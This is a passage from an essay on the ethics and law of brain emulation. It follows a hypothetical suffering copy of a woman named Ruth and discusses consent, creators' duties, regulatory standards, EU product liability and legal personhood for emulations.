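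Chomanski thinks this makes an emulation's position different from ordinary dependence. People choose to depend on their friends, and airline passengers choose to depend on the pilot for their lives, but nobody can ask an emulation whether it wants to exist at the mercy of an operator. He adds in a footnote that the problem would be easier to solve if uploading preserved identity, because people could arrange protection for themselves in advance.

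An operator could treat Ruth's signature only as permission to start the copy, and then regularly ask the copy whether it wants to continue. The hidden fault could also make the copy's answers unreliable, because a copy in constant distress might agree to anything that promised relief, or might agree to continue because it thought its distress was normal. Ruth could appoint an advocate whom the operator doesn't pay, with access to the test results and the power to order a pause. The advocate couldn't consent for the copy in every sense, but could object on its behalf.

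An operator also should not be able to build the consent into the copy. Schwitzgebel and Garza's *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* warns against making human-grade AI that is designed to want to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators. Adjusting Ruth's copy so that it happily accepted poor treatment would have much the same effect.

### What creators owe

Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that someone who creates a mind has duties to it beyond those people owe to strangers. They compare the creator to an employer, a parent and a god. They consider the employer comparison too weak in most cases. The parent comparison fits best if the new mind needs support and its creator shapes its basic character. The god comparison may be better for someone who can reset a simulated world and adjust the moods of everyone in it, and such a person probably has a god's obligation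 to prevent needless suffering.

In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) compare the makers of artificial life to parents or pet owners. They deny that a being matters less because people created it.

Bostrom adds that creators must make fair provision for what they create. For Ruth's copy, this could mean setting aside money for electricity, repairs and storage in case the operator goes bankrupt. He also says that creators share responsibility for the actions of a being whose character they controlled. If a fault made the copy violent, its makers would bear at least some of the blame.

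More parties are involved in making and running Ruth's copy than the one or two parents a child usually has. Schwitzgebel and Garza extend the duties to people who buy an artificial mind or adopt it from a previous caretaker, so an operator couldn't escape them by saying that it only rents out computers. They also think that people who knowingly or negligently accept harmful policies share responsibility for the results. Those people would include regulators and some voters.

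The operator should probably answer first, because it can stop the distress immediately. It could then recover its costs from whoever caused the fault. Otherwise, the emulation might go on suffering while the people who scanned the brain and those who built the model argued over who was at fault.

### Price tiers and a minimum standard

Linssen and Koene expect operators to compete by selling emulation in tiers. A more expensive tier might model more of the brain's chemistry, run faster, make more frequent backups or have better protection against viruses. Competition could lower prices, but people who couldn't afford the higher tiers might have to live with mental or physical impairments. A low tier could also predispose them to mental illness. Rich people's emulations could think faster and earn more, which would widen the gap between rich and poor.

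An emulated person might also find it hard to change operators. They could move if both operators used similar models, but Linssen and Koene warn of "operator lock-in" when the model emulating a person's mind depends closely on one company's hardware.

They therefore suggest laws on minimum fidelity, backups and virus protection, similar to laws on human rights. A law on minimum fidelity would have to specify a passing score, which nobody can yet justify, and an emulation in distress might still pass. A better standard might also require the operator to keep testing the emulation, maintain a working way to pause it and preserve the original scan.

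How strict the standard should be depends partly on whether the copy is the same person as the original. If it is, a ban on cheap emulations could mean that Ruth dies because she can't afford a better one, and she might reasonably prefer a poor copy to none. If the copy is a new person, the ban deprives nobody of life, because someone who is never created loses nothing. The ban might disappoint Ruth, but that is a weak reason to create someone who will suffer. Regulators who don't know which view is right could permit cheap emulations with reduced abilities, such as slower thinking or poor eyesight, but forbid cost-cutting that is likely to affect how pleasant or unpleasant the copy's experiences are.

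Linssen and Koene also suggest giving emulated people ownership of the hardware they run on, just as other people own their bodies, and Sandberg has suggested something similar. An owner could refuse to let the operator switch the machine off or sell it. But ownership wouldn't correct a fault, and a copy might still need updates from the modeller. It would also need the legal capacity to own things. Until it had that, Ruth could leave the hardware to a human trustee who had to use it for the copy's benefit. American states already allow trusts for pets, but a legislature would have to decide whether to allow them for emulations.

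### One regulator or several protectors?

Chomanski doubts that any single authority would reliably protect emulations. He adapts a definition of vulnerability from Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is extremely vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish, only he can supply it, and he is free to withhold it. She becomes less vulnerable if there are more suppliers, if she needs it less, or if something limits his freedom to withhold it. Ruth's copy needs electricity, storage and a working body, and the operator controls all three.

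In Chomanski's main thought experiment, a genie makes an offer to a man called Balthasar. The genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but will also implant a device that lets Balthasar change the child's moods, intelligence and personality, or kill the child instantly. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept if everyone always acts justly, but must refuse if everyone enjoys cruelty. Real people are somewhere in between, so whether it is right to create emulations depends on what restrains the people who control them.

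Licensing, inspection and punishment would restrain them, but the officials in charge would be imperfect too. Chomanski fears that companies would capture the licensing body. He cites studies that found no effect of mandatory abuse reporting or child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He also notes that researchers lack good ways to measure whether the boards that review human experiments protect participants. Democratic control might help, but he doubts voters would be interested enough in emulations to learn how officials treated them.

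His alternative is competition. An emulation with a job could pay a protection agency and switch to another if the first served it badly. Rival agencies would look for neglected emulations because each one would be a potential customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, and countries would then compete for their taxes.

Competition between agencies would suit a healthy emulation with an income better than it would suit Ruth's copy. To switch agencies, the copy would have to notice that something was wrong, which the fault prevents. It would also need money, which constant distress might prevent it from having, and contact with an outsider, which the operator could block. An agency strong enough to rescue the copy would need access to its settings, so the copy would be vulnerable to the agency as well. Chomanski's evidence about child protection shows that official oversight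 can fail, but not that competing agencies would do better, since nobody has compared the two.

Chomanski concedes that competition wouldn't work for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts or say what they want. For them, he suggests allowing other people to sue abusive operators and keep part of the damages. This would reward people for looking for abuse, but it might also tempt them to hope for it or even arrange it. He thinks companies that insured operators might help prevent this. An insurer would have good reason to inspect an emulation before covering it.

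That proposal would also suit Ruth's copy, because a person with a hidden fault can't report it any more than a mouse can. But Chomanski's competing protectors would still need at least one ordinary court to hear the lawsuits and enforce the judgments.

### Pausing, repairing, restoring or deleting

Once the engineer has found the distress, the operator has several options.

| Action | Benefit to the copy | Main problem |
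| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause it | The distress stops at once | A pause that never ends is much like death |
| Repair it | It can continue without the fault | Engineers may change its character or miss the real cause |
| Restore a backup | It loses any damage that built up later | Every backup contains a fault that came from the scan |
| Delete it | It can't suffer again | If the backups go too, nobody can reverse the decision |

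Pausing the emulation should come first because it is quick and keeps the other options open. The operator would then need money for storage and a deadline for deciding what to do next, so that it couldn't use the pause to put off an expensive repair indefinitely.

Restoring a backup could also destroy evidence. If the operator returned the copy to its state on day 0, the copy would lose its memories of the year of distress. That might be kind to the copy, but it would also help a company facing a lawsuit. An independent party should secure the records before anyone restores or repairs the copy.

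The copy might ask to die. Linssen and Koene say that a suffering emulated person could ask the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which they compare to euthanasia. They expect operators to disagree about whether this is acceptable, and the law may limit the choice. If the fault looks repairable, it seems right to pause the copy, try to repair it and ask again. But an operator who responded to every request by trying another repair could keep a copy alive against its will indefinitely. Ruth could limit the number of attempts in advance, and the copy should be free to change that limit while it is well enough to decide.

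Deleting one copy may be less serious if another continues. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into five, all with the same memories, one of whom is killed ten minutes later. This seems less tragic to them than the death of a being with no duplicates. But they think other cases could be more tragic than an ordinary death, such as the destruction of an artificial twin with a thousand years left to live. A version of Ruth's copy that had lived separately for a year, made friends and learned new music would be much harder to replace than one that had existed for ten minutes.

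Koene's question about discarding imperfect emulations during model selection is more disturbing when the emulation is of a person rather than a mouse. If engineers tried 500 settings for two minutes each, the rejected versions would together have lived for almost 17 hours, and many might wake up believing they were Ruth. Deleting a version that has lived separately for two minutes may be a small loss if a nearly identical one survives, but terror during those two minutes would be as real as any other. The engineers should therefore worry more about what the rejected versions feel while they run than about deleting them. They could begin each full run with the copy under a simulated anaesthetic.

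### Where present law stops

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is the law closest to this case. It replaces the 1985 rules on defective products and explicitly includes software. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from 9 December.

Under the directive, only a natural person can be the injured party, which on any ordinary reading means a human being, and damage to the defective product itself is excluded. Ruth's copy would legally be the defective product, so its distress would not be compensated. Ruth's daughter might have a claim if learning about the distress made her ill, because the directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, but she would be compensated only for her own suffering.

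Much of the directive would suit the copy well if legislators allowed somebody to claim on its behalf.

| Rule in the directive | How it would help the copy |
| --- | --- |
| A company must disclose relevant evidence once a claim looks plausible | The copy's advocate could obtain its test results |
| A court must presume a defect or its causal role if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows it is likely | The advocate wouldn't have to trace the distress to one synapse |
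| Several companies can each be liable for the whole damage | The scanner and modeller couldn't delay payment by blaming each other |
| An outsider's contribution doesn't reduce a company's liability for a defect | A company that sold insecure software couldn't blame only the attacker |
| A maker can be liable for failing to supply safety updates under its control | The modeller would have to keep maintaining the copy |
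| A contract can't exclude liability to the injured person | Ruth's signature wouldn't protect the companies |

Under the directive, a company isn't liable if it proves that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Since no instrument detects experience, a modeller might use this defence whenever a copy turned out to be suffering. The defence should fail if the defect is a coarse clock, which engineers can find by running the model again, but it might succeed if the defect is missing chemistry that changed only how pain felt. The directive also wouldn't cover the 500 rejected versions, because a company isn't liable for a product it never put on the market or into service.

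*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive, and how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. Recent incidents have included harm during testing, before a system was on sale. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European lawmakers are split over bringing liability rules back. One Green member of the European Parliament said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison works for people whom AI harms, but Ruth's copy would itself be the product, and the law would have to protect it.

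Research law doesn't fill the gap. The EU's 2010 directive on animal experiments covers live vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, so it doesn't cover an emulated mouse. American rules on human research protect a "living individual". Ruth is dead, and a court would probably not regard her copy as living. Chomanski considers extending the American Animal Welfare Act to emulated animals, but cites scholars who say officials don't fully enforce it even for real ones.

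At least two American states, Idaho and Utah, have gone further, with laws that rule out legal personhood for artificial intelligence, according to *The stakes of AI moral status*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A lawyer could argue that a copy of a human brain isn't artificial intelligence. But if a court disagreed, the copy could not own its hardware or hire one of Chomanski's agencies in its own name in those states.

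### Would personhood hide the people responsible?

Pope Leo XIV defended that kind of restriction on 30 October 2026, in a speech to a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he warned about giving AI systems rights or legal personality. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* describes his concern that this could obscure human responsibility. Marcus's *Report from the Vatican* (2026) quotes him as saying that people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" applications of AI.

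Legal rights meant to protect an emulation could also shift the blame for its distress onto it. If Ruth's copy became a legal person and owned its hardware, the operator could claim that the copy was responsible for its own maintenance and had caused its distress by neglecting it.

But a victim without legal standing can't bring a complaint. According to the LessWrong discussion, anyone who wants to protect artificial minds of any kind from mistreatment will eventually have to deal with legal personhood, including the ability to sue. Leo was mainly concerned with who answers for what an AI system does, but Ruth's copy needs someone to answer for what people have done to it.

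The law can grant partial personhood. A small child can sue through an adult without becoming responsible for her own care. An emulation could have the same right to sue through an advocate while its makers and operator kept all their duties. Chomanski suggests that outsiders could sue on behalf of emulated animals, which wouldn't require the animals to be legal persons. Either arrangement would meet much of Leo's concern, though he might still object to calling the copy's protection a right.

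### When anyone can run the model

All these proposals assume that someone can find the operator. If Ruth's scan or the finished model leaked online, thousands of strangers could become operators, and most would run it without an advocate, insurer or inspector. The company could publish a repair but couldn't make anyone install it, and nobody could pause every copy.

The fly models that people run at home already spread this way, though the chance that one of them suffers is much lower. The EU directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would exempt many hobbyists. But a company that released a model as part of its business could still be liable for injuries to human users, even if the model was free. Anyone who substantially modified the model and then supplied it commercially would count as its manufacturer.

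Bostrom argues that people should avoid starting something now if it will hurt someone who doesn't exist yet. Publishing an open model with a known fault, or one that starts in pain by default, fits this description even if someone else runs it, though the publishers can reasonably say that they didn't choose what a stranger would do with the software. The person who runs it is responsible too, and would be mainly to blame for deliberate cruelty.

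Publishers can no longer repair a model once it is public, so most of their responsibility concerns what they do before release. For a fly, it may be enough to test the default settings, document any states that can't stop once they start, and include an automatic pause for them. The maker of the webcam fly has already documented one such state. No documentation would be enough for an emulated person. Ruth might accept the risks of being run by one operator she had chosen, but she couldn't meaningfully consent on behalf of every copy that a stranger might run.
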